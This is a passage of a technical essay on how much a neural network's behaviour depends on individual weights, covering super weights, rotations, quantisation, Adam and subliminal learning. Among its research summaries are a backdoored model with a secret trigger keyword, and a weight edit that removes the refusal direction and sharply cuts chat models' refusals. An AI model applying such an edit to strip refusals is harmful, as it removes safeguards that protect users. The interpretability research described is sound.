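(−1, 1, 0, 0)
(0, −1, 1, 0)
(0, 0, −1, 1)

A convolutional layer computes the same function as the fully connected layer but stores only two weights, −1 and 1, which its program applies at every position. Both layers respond equally to an edge wherever it appears. In the fully connected layer, this depends on the weights, so changing the 1 in the second row to 2 makes the layer respond more strongly to an edge in the middle. No change to the convolutional layer's two weights can have this effect, so the equal treatment of positions is a part of its behaviour that does not depend on the values in its file.

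### A single weight that ruins a language model

A single weight can be necessary for a model's behaviour. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that setting one weight to zero in Llama-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, left it unable to write sensible text. They call such a weight a super weight.

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
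|---|---|---|
| None | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.14% | 1,211 |
| The 7,000 other largest weights set to zero | 69.22% | 6.08 |
| Super weight set to zero, its main effect restored | 50.09% | 721 |

The super weight is in the model's third layer, where it connects hidden neuron 7003 to coordinate 3968 of the residual stream. The neuron is already unusually active at one position in the text, and the super weight multiplies this activation into an enormous value in the stream. Each layer adds to the stream without erasing it, so the value persists through the later layers, at the same position and size whatever the prompt. Removing the super weight reduced this value by 75%.

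The super weight helps suppress very common words and punctuation. Without it, the average probability of "the" doubled and that of a comma rose tenfold. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. With the weight removed, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

Yu and colleagues removed the weight but put the enormous value back, to test whether losing that value explained all the damage. They report recovering about 42% of the lost accuracy. That figure is doubtful, because two of the seven restored scores match the intact model's to the second decimal place, which looks like a copying error. On the other five tests, the recovery is about 31%. Either way, the weight also matters through its effects at other positions.

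*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the collapse in five models, using the coordinates published by Yu and colleagues. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights raised the perplexity from 13 to nearly 48,000. The larger OLMo-7B had a similar rise but still answered 60.5% of a set of school science questions correctly, down from 73.3%. The questions were multiple choice with four options, and a model can do better than chance on these even when it can no longer write coherent text.

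Subramanian and colleagues also conclude that some language models have no super weights, but their evidence does not support this. They zeroed the two largest weights in five further models and saw no effect. However, Yu and colleagues find super weights through the activation spikes they cause, and had already reported that a super weight need not be the largest weight. The null result therefore shows only that size is a poor way to find super weights.

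A similar problem affects their training experiment. Training only the 100 largest weights of OLMo-1B reduced its score on the science questions from 60.65% to 25.30%, which is close to guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised it to 64.18%. They call the 100 weights super weights, but Yu and colleagues found no more than six super weights in any model. The experiment still shows that weights with large effects can be bad choices to train on their own.

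Models also differ in how much they depend on one coordinate. According to *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), removing a single channel of LLaDA-8B, which generates text by filling in gaps rather than writing from left to right, reduced it to repeating itself. Removing the largest channel of Llama-3.1-8B lowered its accuracy only slightly. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* similarly reports that in models that divide their feed-forward layers into many "experts", a very small number of these larger units are crucial.

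### The same weight after a rotation

A defender of geometry can reply that "one weight" is a fact about the coordinates. Suppose a neuron writes to a stream with two coordinates, and its outgoing weights are the column (10, 0). Now rotate the stream with the matrix used earlier, whose first column is (0.6, 0.8). The neuron's outgoing weights become

10·(0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8).

Setting the 10 to zero in the original network removes everything the neuron writes. Setting the 6 to zero in the rotated network leaves (0, 8), which still has 6.4 of the original 10 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Removing everything there requires zeroing both the 6 and the 8. In Llama-7B, the stream has 4,096 coordinates. A typical rotation would leave the model's function unchanged but spread the super weight over 4,096 entries, each about 1/64 as large as the original. Zeroing any one of them would remove about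 1/4,096 of the squared length.

In both networks, the damaging change subtracts 10 times the neuron's activation along one direction of the stream. This is a rank-one change to the matrix, meaning that it is the product of a single column and a single row. Rotating the stream turns the column without altering the rank. The number of super weights, however, depends on the coordinates. Yu and colleagues count six in Phi-3-mini, but these belong to only two neurons, each of which writes to the same three coordinates, and a suitable rotation would merge one neuron's three weights into one.

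Wang et al. (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, studied a closely related phenomenon, in which some tokens' stream vectors become extremely long. They traced it to the leading singular vector of a matrix that approximates part of the network. This vector is the input direction that the matrix stretches most, so rotating the stream rotates this direction too.

The reply affects what local necessity means. Whether a weight matters "with the others held fixed" depends on which others are held fixed, and a change of coordinates changes them. Zeroing the first entry while keeping the second turns (10, 0) into (0, 0), but turns (6, 8) into (0, 8). The model still depends on the values, however. In both versions, a specific change to the numbers destroys the model, and someone with the file can say which change it is.

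The reply also applies to only one end of the super weight. The other end is neuron 7003, a hidden neuron. The permitted changes can renumber or rescale any hidden neuron, which makes the super weight's size partly arbitrary, but they cannot mix the neuron with others. Under all these changes, it remains true that the model fails without what this one neuron adds along one particular direction.

If a weight of 6 connects two hidden layers of ReLU units with no residual stream between them, rescaling can turn it into 12 or 0.5, but cannot make it zero or negative or spread it over several connections. In these networks, any change that preserves behaviour for every setting of the weights also preserves the pattern of zeros and signs. In a transformer, the nearest equivalent to such a weight is the dot product of a later neuron's incoming weights with an earlier neuron's outgoing weights, which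 rotating the residual stream leaves unchanged.

### Editing 0.016% of a model

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew wide attention to edits of small parts of a network. Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab published it as a blog post on 2 November 2026. They asked OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra to repair a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by changing its weights directly, without gradient-based training. Astra changed 131,072 of about 800 million weights, or 0.016%. The small model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

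The edit reduced a known fault in the small model, which often repeated the same reasoning without reaching an answer. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) that 93% of the model's answers on MATH-500 hit the limit of 32,768 tokens before the edit, and 33.1% did afterwards. The share of answers that ended in time therefore rose from 7% to about 67%, which is more than enough to account for the better score. The model's score on an instruction-following test also rose, from 21% to 62.3%. Astra did not significantly improve the mathematics of Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeated itself. The Czech site Root.cz likewise attributes most of the gain to fixing a fault rather than to new mathematical ability.

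Astra found the edit by using Python to analyse the model, not just by looking at the numbers. According to Inc. Russia, it tested its hypotheses on mathematics problems in a session that lasted about 20 hours. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that such an edit may result from search instead of understanding. *WeightBench* (2026), which tests the ability to edit weights under limits on computing and edit size, found that current models still cannot repair weights precisely without causing serious damage elsewhere.

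*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), a working note from the Alan Turing Institute, cites Matthew Honnibal's objection that the post's claim of "natively" reading weights covers very different experiments, only three of which used the raw weights alone. It also cites Curtis Pyke, who found that the gain on MATH-500 shrinks sharply when the small model uses other sampling settings. Neel Nanda called the work "old school mechanistic interpretability research rather than anything spooky". Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford suggests in Hindustan Times that Astra could do this only because its training included earlier experiments by people.

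For premise 2, the method of discovery matters less than the edit's success. Changing a tiny part of the weights and keeping the rest made a large difference to the outputs, which is local necessity for a group of weights. The result does not show that the model's mathematical ability lies in those 131,072 weights. That ability must have existed before the edit, mostly in weights that Astra left unchanged, and the fault had hidden it.

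The edit can also be described geometrically. According to iXBT, Astra identified a direction in two of the model's layers that was linked to the repetition, and adjusted the weights along it. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) places this work alongside earlier editing methods such as ROME, which Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2022. ROME makes a rank-one change to the output matrix of one feed-forward layer so that a language model will, for example, say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. This change can alter nearly every weight in the matrix while involving very few directions.

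A successful edit does not prove that the original behaviour was located where the edit was made. Peter Hase and colleagues tested this for ROME in 2023 by comparing the layers where a standard tracing method found a fact with the layers where editing the fact worked best. They found almost no relation between the two.

### How much of a value matters

A network can depend on an individual weight without depending on its exact value. When Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by various factors instead of removing them, a modest increase slightly improved accuracy. A super weight has to be large, but its trained value was not the best one for those tests.

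Other networks tolerate much less change to their weights. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) had language models write the weights of networks that play simple unpublished games. When the best language model could use feedback, its networks solved 56% of episodes on new levels. Random changes to the weights about as large as the first update of PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, removed most of this success.

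A network can perform a task even when the values of its weights barely reflect that task. In 2019, Hattie Zhou, Janice Lan and colleagues set some weights to zero in networks with random, untrained weights. When they chose which weights to keep by a simple rule, a network classified up to 86% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. When they optimised the choice instead, accuracy rose to about 95% or more. They called the list of weights to keep a supermask.

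In 2020, Vivek Ramanujan, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues gave every connection in a network a fixed random weight and a score. The network used only the connections with the highest scores, and gradient descent adjusted the scores but never the weights. After this search, part of a large random network recognised photographs about as well as ResNet-34, a smaller network trained in the usual way. Their best results used weights of equal size that differed only in sign.

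Random weights are enough because parallel connections add up. Suppose a task needs a connection of strength 0.37, and the random network has parallel connections of 0.61, −0.24 and 0.15. Keeping the first two and dropping the third gives 0.61 − 0.24 = 0.37. With enough random connections, some selection comes close to any required strength. Eran Malach and colleagues proved in 2020 that a sufficiently large random ReLU network contains a close approximation of any given smaller ReLU network.

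Supermasks show that training doesn't have to store what it learns in finely adjusted values. The network still needs stored information about the task, but the mask now holds it. Recording which 30% of the connections to keep takes about 0.88 bits per connection, so the mask for a network with 69 million weights needs about 7.6 megabytes. The surviving random values are also locally necessary. Redrawing them under the same mask would replace 0.61 and −0.24 with two other numbers, and the sum would no longer be 0.37.

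Zhou and colleagues took networks that had been trained, pruned and reset to their initial weights, then replaced those weights with other values. The networks trained well as long as each weight kept its original sign, and much worse when the signs changed. This suggested that the sign of a starting weight matters more than its size.

Later work qualified this result. Jonathan Frankle, David Schwab and Ari Morcos reported in 2020 that deeper networks, after brief training, lost their advantage when random values replaced their weights, even with the signs kept. In 2025, Junghun Oh, Sungyong Baik and Kyoung Mu Lee found support for a narrower version of the idea. A random network could reach performance close to that of a trained sparse network if it took on that network's signs and pattern of zeros, provided that the sparse network had been trained in a way that prepared for this.

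All these experiments on signs retrain the networks after replacing the values. They therefore concern behaviour in the wider sense, and show which properties of the starting weights help training. They do not show that a finished network would keep its function if one replaced the size of every weight but kept its sign.

The signs of some weights also depend on the choice of coordinates. The networks in these experiments classify images with ReLU units, and rescaling a ReLU unit never changes a sign. But in a transformer's residual stream, reversing every coordinate axis flips the sign of every weight that reads from or writes to the stream, without changing any output. The sign of a weight that writes to the stream can therefore be interpreted only alongside the signs of the weights that read from it, and vice versa.

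### Reading weights without running the network

The essay *Reading Made-Up Minds* argues that, because of superposition, we learn nothing from looking at a single weight. The extent of superposition is disputed, but there is a simpler reason for weights that touch the residual stream. Their values depend on the choice of axes, so rotating the axes changes them. Researchers can instead directly read products of weights that end at something with a label.

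For language models, the labels are the tokens of the vocabulary. Mor Geva and colleagues showed in 2022 how to interpret a neuron's outgoing weights w by multiplying them by the output head W_U, which gives one score per token. The product W_U w shows how much the neuron raises or lowers each token's score when it fires, if one ignores the later layers and the final normalisation. In many cases, the tokens with the highest values shared a recognisable topic.

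Suppose the head has the row (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog", and a neuron's outgoing weights are (2, −1). The products are 2 and −1, so the neuron promotes "cat" and suppresses "dog". After the rotation used above, the neuron's weights are (2, 1), and the rows of the head are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The neuron's second weight has changed from −1 to 1, but the products are still 0.6·2 + 0.8·1 = 2 and −0.8·2 + 0.6·1 = −1.

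The method needs no inputs, but it needs the vocabulary. If someone swapped the labels "cat" and "dog", the same numbers would give the opposite reading. The method works best in the later layers, where little computation remains between the neuron and the output. In 2023, Guy Dar and colleagues extended it to attention, whose weights can also be expressed as a table of relations between tokens. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek and colleagues recount how Astra used a method published by Elhage and colleagues, multiplying weight matrices, to find the attention heads that copy earlier text in small language models.

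The same study tested whether Astra could recognise what a small network does from its raw weights. Goworek and colleagues repeated the test with four networks trained to play video games. Astra named the right game in all 12 attempts, but did no better than chance when they shuffled the numbers within each matrix. Willison (2026) reported that Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, could also interpret weights. In Goworek and colleagues' larger trial, that model named the right game in 50 of 132 attempts, compared with 17 of 116 for shuffled weights.

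Each first-layer weight also corresponds to a known square and type of object, because the games give each network a 10 × 10 grid with separate channels for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. If an object never appears in a square, training leaves the weights for that object and square at their small initial values. A map of the weight sizes therefore shows where objects appear. The paddle in Breakout, for example, shows up as a row at the bottom.

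Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on new games. On a version of Whac-A-Mole, Astra found all nine holes. In a less trained network that used only six holes, it found exactly those six, so it must have obtained the layout from the weights. But it did not work out that the player hits a mole by choosing the action "do nothing", because no label or grid position indicates this.

Weights that a designer has chosen are much easier to read. Astra wrote a Breakout network in which only 815 of 20,486 weights are nonzero. Two language models, working separately and without running the network, translated these weights into Python programs that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. They also reproduced its outputs when the researchers told them nothing about the game, and one guessed which inputs were the ball and the paddle. So the pattern of connections can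 sometimes suggest what the inputs represent.

Trained networks look very different from the readable Breakout network. One trained on the same game uses nearly all its weights, most of them small. Astra also had to write a network to recognise handwritten digits, a task that no short program does well. That network reached about 50% accuracy, compared with 97% for a trained network and 82% for comparing each image with the average image of each digit. The Breakout network is therefore poor evidence that trained weights can be read in the same way.

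Goworek and colleagues also gave Astra the weights of two small language models, one of which they had trained to produce gibberish after a secret keyword. Without running any code, Astra picked out the altered model in 10 of 10 attempts. It again relied on the vocabulary, because certain rare tokens had trained embeddings in one model and seemingly untouched ones in the other. It never found the keyword. When the researchers added the gibberish only in a short final stage of training, Astra was right in 7 of 10 attempts, and guessing would do at least as well about one time in six.

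### What preference training changes

In preference training, a model learns from pairs of answers which one people prefer. In 2024, Andrew Lee and colleagues used the vocabulary method to study how this training makes a model less offensive. They found neurons in GPT-2 whose outgoing weights promote swear words, then trained the model to prefer inoffensive text. The model produced fewer swear words, but the outgoing weights of these neurons hardly changed. Instead, small changes throughout the network shifted the stream so that the neurons fired less. When Lee and colleagues increased the incoming weights of a few of these neurons, the offensive text returned.

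Someone who listed the weights that changed most would have missed these neurons, and someone who read the neurons' outgoing weights would have thought the model was as offensive as before. Yushi Yang and colleagues later estimated that the neurons most associated with offensive output accounted for no more than about a quarter of the effect in the models they studied. They attributed most of it to small shifts across many other neurons.

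Refusal is easier to locate, though as a direction and not as a set of weights. Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that chat models depend heavily on one direction r of the residual stream when they refuse harmful requests. If r has length 1, replacing every writer W with

W − r rᵀW

prevents the network from writing along r. For r = (0.6, 0.8), a writer's column (10, 0) becomes (6.4, −4.8), which is at a right angle to r. This edit sharply reduced refusals in all 13 models they tested. It alters almost every weight in every writer, but if someone rotates the model, r rotates with it and the edit has the same effect.

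*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* finds directions in the space of all the weights that correspond to traits, such as flattering the user. It briefly trains one copy of a model towards a trait and another towards its opposite, then subtracts the second copy's weights from the first's. Adding or subtracting a multiple of this difference strengthens or weakens the trait, and often carries over to new situations better than adding a vector to the activations does. The subtraction makes sense because both copies start from the same weights and so use the same coordinates. Rotating one copy first would leave its outputs unchanged, but the difference would then consist mostly of the rotation.

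## How networks with the same outputs differ under rounding and further training

Two rotated copies of a network give the same outputs as long as the arithmetic is exact and the weights don't change. From here on, "behaviour" also includes how a network responds to rounding and further training.

### Rounding after a rotation

Four bits can store 16 different values. A common scheme uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7 and multiplies them by a step size, chosen so that the largest number in a list comes to 7 steps. One very large number therefore makes the steps coarse for all the others. The pair (7, 0.4) has a step of 1 and rounds to (7, 0). Rotating the original pair by 45 degrees gives about (4.67, 5.23). The step is now about 0.75, and rounding changes only the first number, to 4.49. Rotating the result back gives (6.87, 0.53), which is 0.18 away from the original pair, compared with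 0.4 without the rotation.

Rotation can also increase rounding error. Rounding to whole numbers leaves the pair (7, 3) unchanged, but rotating it by 45 degrees first produces an error of about 0.2. The error depends on the coordinates because the permitted values form a grid aligned with the axes.

Language models tend to have a few extremely large activations, so rotating them before rounding usually helps. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos et al., 2024) rotates the residual stream with a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign, so it spreads an extreme value evenly over all coordinates. With weights, activations and stored keys and values at 4 bits, the perplexity of Llama-2 70B on Wikipedia text rose by at most 0.47, and the model kept 99% of its accuracy on tests that give no worked examples. At 6 and 8 bits, Llama-2 models showed no loss even with the simplest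 rounding.

These figures do not isolate the effect of rotation, since *QuaRot* by default also uses a more careful method than simple rounding for the 4-bit weights. *QuaRot* also rotates the hidden units and the keys with rotary encoding, which the rotation theorem does not cover. The weights can absorb the rotation of the stream but not these additional rotations, so the program has to carry them out each time it runs.

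*Gauge Quant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison. Its method learns rotations during a short period of further training. A penalty on the largest activations adjusts the rotations but not the weights, which are trained only on the ordinary loss. A control model received the same further training without the rotations. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better.

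| Model and precision | Original | Further training | Further training and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, 16 bits | 9.24 | 9.56 | 9.56 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, 4-bit weights | 25.62 | 27.69 | 16.76 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, 4-bit weights and activations | 187.8 | 199.3 | 61.2 |
| Llama-2 7B, 16 bits | 4.07 | 4.08 | 4.08 |
| Llama-2 7B, 4-bit weights | 11.16 | 13.22 | 5.45 |
| Llama-2 7B, 4-bit weights and activations | 8.22 | 9.25 | 6.73 |

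The last two columns agree at 16 bits, as they should if the models differ only by a rotation, but not at 4 bits. The sizes of the gaps are less certain, because Bento and Seabra measured perplexity on a single passage of 2,048 tokens. The original Llama model also did better with its activations rounded than without, which is hard to explain, and they did not investigate it.

Lower perplexity did not always come with higher accuracy. With weights and activations at 4 bits, rotation raised the Qwen model's average accuracy on five reasoning tests from 39.95% to 42.25% but lowered the Llama model's from 60.86% to 59.40%. For the 4-bit activations in the table, each group of 128 shared one step size. When all the activations for a token shared one step size, every version of both models failed, with perplexities above 1,400.

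### Gradient descent and Adam

Further training can separate rotated copies too, depending on the algorithm. Write all the weights of a network as one long list θ, and let L(θ) be the training loss. Rotating the residual stream multiplies θ by a large orthogonal matrix T, which consists of copies of the small rotation Q. The outputs stay the same, so L(Tθ) = L(θ). Differentiating both sides gives

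∇L(Tθ) = T∇L(θ),

where ∇L is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. The rotated copy's gradient is thus the original gradient, rotated. Gradient descent with step size η moves the copy to

Tθ − ηT∇L(θ) = T(θ − η∇L(θ)),

which is the original network's new position, rotated. The same holds for every later step. If both networks see the same data in the same order, they compute the same function throughout training. The proof needs the normalisation gains to be merged into the readers. If a network trains its gains separately, its rotated copy has no matching numbers to train.

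The proof fails for rescaling because T is then not orthogonal. A weight that is 3 times as large has a gradient 1/3 as large, so a gradient step moves it 1/3 as far, when it would have to move 3 times as far for the two networks to keep matching. A small gradient step changes the output on (1, 0) in proportion to 3² + (1/3)² = 9.11 in the rescaled XOR network and 1² + 1² = 2 in the original, which explains the four-and-a-half-fold difference mentioned at the start.

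Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. On the first step, this estimate equals the gradient's size, so every weight moves by the same amount η, up or down. If the gradient is (3, 4), Adam moves the weights by −η(1, 1). Rotating the coordinates with the matrix Q from the two-dimensional example changes the gradient to (−1.4, 4.8), and Adam then moves the weights by −η(−1, 1). In the original coordinates, this move is −η(0.2, 1.4), which is 37 degrees away from the first.

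In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) tested this on small transformers that learned to add numbers modulo 47. In each experiment, Singh trained two copies of a network, one with the queries and keys of every attention head rotated. The copies computed the same function at the start and were trained on the same data. As a control, Singh also trained pairs whose weights differed only by a disturbance of 10⁻⁷, to see how far rounding errors alone would make the two networks diverge.

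Under gradient descent, the rotated pairs stayed as close as the control pairs. Under Adam, they separated about 10,000 times as much as the controls at the first step. By the end of training, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%. Rotation does not affect these products, so Adam had made the two copies compute different functions, not just represent the same function in different coordinates. A version of Adam that uses one shared scale for all weights kept the pairs together. Muon, a newer algorithm that treats each weight matrix as a whole, also did so, apart from differences caused by its own numerical errors.

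Copies that separate during training can still perform about equally well. When Singh repeated the test with low-rank adaptation, Adam again separated the copies at once, but their losses on new text differed by less than 0.001. Singh also aligned two Adam-trained copies and averaged their weights, which raised the loss per character by 0.052, or about 5% in perplexity. Averaging copies trained with the algorithms that respect rotation caused essentially no increase. Averaging copies fine-tuned from an already trained GPT-2 did not raise the loss either, so the coordinates seem to matter most early in training.

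Singh also estimated how much of Adam's distinctive outcome comes from its dependence on coordinates. In a task of recovering a simple matrix from incomplete measurements, Adam's error was 0.570, against 0.201 for the version with one scale for all weights. A variant that gave different weights different scales, but whose behaviour did not change when the coordinates were rotated, had an error of 0.461. By that measure, dependence on coordinates explains about 30% of the gap between Adam and the single-scale version.

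### Coordinates that help or hinder training

Adam often learns faster in a network's ordinary coordinates than in rotated ones. In *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024), a GPT-2 model with 125 million weights trained significantly worse when Adam worked in rotated coordinates, even though the network and its loss surface were the same.

*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) varied how many weights each rotation mixed. Adam performed worse as the rotations mixed more weights, and worst when they mixed all the weights together. Mixing only the weights that feed the same output neuron did no harm. Rotating the residual stream mixes the weights of a layer that reads from it in this way, which may be why Elhage and colleagues' transformer with random rotations around its stream still learned normally.

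Several recent optimisers are designed to make better use of this freedom. Gong and colleagues rotate each gradient into coordinates chosen for the current step, apply a rule such as Adam's, and rotate the result back. Besides the gain over AdamW, they report training 1.1 to 1.15 times as efficient as with Muon, in models that use up to 8 billion weights per token. In their comparisons, the choice of rotation mattered more than the choice of rule. They suggest that such methods work by exploiting rotations of the stream and the attention heads that leave the network's outputs unchanged, because the loss falls faster from some of these equivalent networks than from others.

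*Dead-Direction Conditioners* (Shirodkar, 2026) takes the opposite approach by making the choice of coordinates irrelevant. Its method separates the part of each gradient that lies along function-preserving directions from the rest, and stops Adam from drifting along those directions. When a 12-layer language model was trained far past the point of fitting its data, the final gap between its loss on new text and its training loss was 0.67, compared with 5.88 for AdamW. Few people would train a model for that long, so the result is better evidence that the coordinates affect the outcome than that this optimiser is preferable.

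### What the starting weights leave behind

Some function-preserving transformations leave a permanent record of where training began. Take a ReLU unit with a list of incoming weights w and one outgoing weight v. Multiplying w by a factor slightly above 1 and dividing v by the same factor moves the weights in the direction (w, −v), and the loss does not change. The gradient therefore has no component in that direction. As *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) explains, training by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with vanishingly small steps, then always moves at right angles to it. It follows that the quantity

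‖w‖² − v²

never changes during training.

This quantity is 1² + 1² − 1² = 1 for the first hidden unit of the XOR network and 3² + 3² − (1/3)² ≈ 17.9 for the rescaled unit. The two networks would never reach the same weights under gradient flow, however long they trained on the same data.

The simplest case is a network with two weights that computes y = v·w·x and has to learn y = 6x. Suppose one copy starts with w = 2 and v = 2, and another with w = 4 and v = 1, so both compute 4x at first. Training does not change w² − v², which is 0 in the first copy and 15 in the second. The first copy therefore ends with w = v = 2.45, and the second with w = 4.14 and v = 1.45. The task requires only that the two weights multiply to 6, so the individual values in the trained network depend partly on its starting weights.

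*Neural Mechanics* (2020) derives conservation laws for several transformations. For example, when a head's scores pass through softmax, the sum of the head's rows keeps its starting value, because adding the same vector to every row leaves the probabilities unchanged. Physicists know the general principle as Noether's theorem, which links each continuous symmetry of a physical system to a conserved quantity, such as rotational symmetry to angular momentum.

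In real training, the laws hold only approximately. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) notes that finite steps and random batches of data break them slightly. Weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, breaks them more. It shrinks the difference ‖w‖² − v² exponentially, so the initial imbalance between w and v gradually disappears. Bento and Seabra point out that weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, which a rotation preserves but a general invertible transformation does not. Weight decay can therefore erase the traces of a rescaling but not those of a rotation.

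Not every symmetry yields a conserved quantity. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) argues that the link between the two is looser for gradient flow than earlier work suggested, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether all conserved quantities come from known symmetries. A joint rotation of many weight vectors generally conserves nothing under gradient flow, although it does prevent the weights from moving in the direction of the rotation. In this case, the network's dependence on its starting coordinates follows from the earlier proof that rotated copies stay rotated copies during training.

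Optimisers with momentum, which keep moving in the direction of past steps, do have conserved quantities for rotation. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026) shows that these quantities resemble the angular momentum of a spinning body. In a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, rotations within attention heads account for 580,608 directions, about 0.5% of the total. Some physics-inspired optimisers can waste much of their motion circling through these directions. Silverstein and colleagues therefore add random, untrained biases to the queries and values, which give each head a preferred direction and remove the symmetry. This narrowed the gap between simple optimisers and more complex ones, and sometimes closed it. Shirodkar's optimiser instead gains by respecting the symmetry, so the benefit of either approach depends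 on how the optimiser handles the redundant directions.

### Gradients as a measure of importance

Engineers also use gradients to decide which parts of a trained network matter. A large gradient on an attention head suggests that removing the head would hurt performance. *Same Function, Different Gradients* shows that this inference depends on the choice of coordinates. Multiplying a head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c doesn't change the outputs, but it divides the query gradients by c and multiplies the key gradients by c. Choosing a suitable c for each head can therefore produce any ranking of the heads by gradient size. A rotation would not change the ranking, because it preserves the length of each head's gradient.

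In 66 comparisons on language classifiers, the three top-ranked heads before and after such a rescaling typically had only one in common. In the most extreme case, two copies of a film-review classifier made identical predictions but produced lists of 22 heads to remove that differed in four heads. Removing the listed heads left one copy with 50.92% accuracy, no better than guessing between two options, and the other with 94.84%.

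That case is the largest of 14 similar tests, so it shows a possible result rather than a typical one. The queries and keys in the study's eight public models were also nearly balanced to begin with, and factors between 0.837 and 1.077 would have balanced them exactly. Conservation laws and weight decay would both help explain this, since the two sets of weights usually start at similar sizes and training then does little to separate them. But some tools, including some that prepare models for rounding, rescale models before anyone measures gradients. Balancing the weights before measuring removed the disagreement in every test.

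### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect, which they called subliminal learning, that seems to depend on how two networks' weights are related. They gave a language model, the teacher, a preference for an animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any explicit reference to the animal and trained a second model, the student, on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's. In their experiments, the effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same model, but not when the two had independent starting weights.

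They also gave a proof for the first step of training. Suppose both models start from the weights θ₀, and the teacher's new trait moves its weights by a small amount Δ. On an unrelated input, the teacher's output shifts by about JΔ, where J is the table of slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. The student tries to match the shifted output. For a squared error, its first gradient step is

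δ = ηJᵀJΔ.

The same J appears twice because, as *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) stresses, models with the same starting weights have the same slopes. The inner product of the student's step with the teacher's is

δ·Δ = η‖JΔ‖²,

which cannot be negative. It is positive whenever the unrelated outputs reveal anything at all about the teacher's change. The student thus moves towards the teacher in weight space, and *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how the shared part of the movement also strengthens the trait.

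A simple model has two weights, a and b, both 0 at first. One output, a + b, stands for the numbers, and another, a, stands for the trait. Training the teacher on the trait moves it to a = 1, b = 0, so its number output becomes 1. The student starts with both weights at 0 and learns only to match that number. Gradient descent raises both weights equally, to 0.5 each, so the student's trait output rises to 0.5 although its training did not include the trait. A second student, whose trait output is a − b, also starts with every output at 0 and ends with both weights at 0.5, but its trait output stays at 0.

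Two models with the same outputs can respond differently to the same training, but this does not establish that behaviour lies in the particular weights, because the student does not need the teacher's actual numbers. The teacher influences the student only through outputs, and gradient descent treats rotated copies alike. A student that starts as a rotated copy of θ₀ would therefore pass through the same functions as an unrotated one and pick up the same trait, even though almost none of its weights would match the teacher's. The two models must share the matrix JJᵀ, which contains the inner products between the gradients of different outputs. This is also geometry, but of gradients rather than representations. Rescaling can change it, and under Adam even a rotated student could learn something different.

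*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the proof guarantees alignment only for the first step. A larger change in the teacher produces a clearer signal at first, but it also moves the teacher further from the common starting point, and the slopes no longer agree at that distance.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested what teacher and student must share. They used variants of Pythia-160M, a larger model related to the one in McCann's tests, and counted how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The last column gives the typical increase in those students' probability of naming the animal, in percentage points.

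| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same trained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |

Only the first row meets the condition of the proof, because the models in the second row had diverged during their original training. The fall from 35.3 to 6.0 is consistent with the argument. In the other rows, transfer still occurred far more often than chance, so shared starting weights are not necessary for it. In OLMo, a second family of models, shared training text helped transfer more than shared starting weights did.

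Some of the transfer has simpler explanations. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that appeared equally often, Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference. In other experiments, the student learned from the teacher's full list of next-token probabilities, and models with different weights did about as well as identical ones. Those lists include probabilities for animal names, and omitting them greatly reduced the transfer in a related test.

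*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) questions how general the effect is, having found that a trait often weakens or disappears if the student's standing instructions change between training and testing. But the title's claim is too strong, because Tang and colleagues also obtained transfer without low-rank adaptation (LoRA), using plain gradient descent on all the weights.

### Sharp and flat minima

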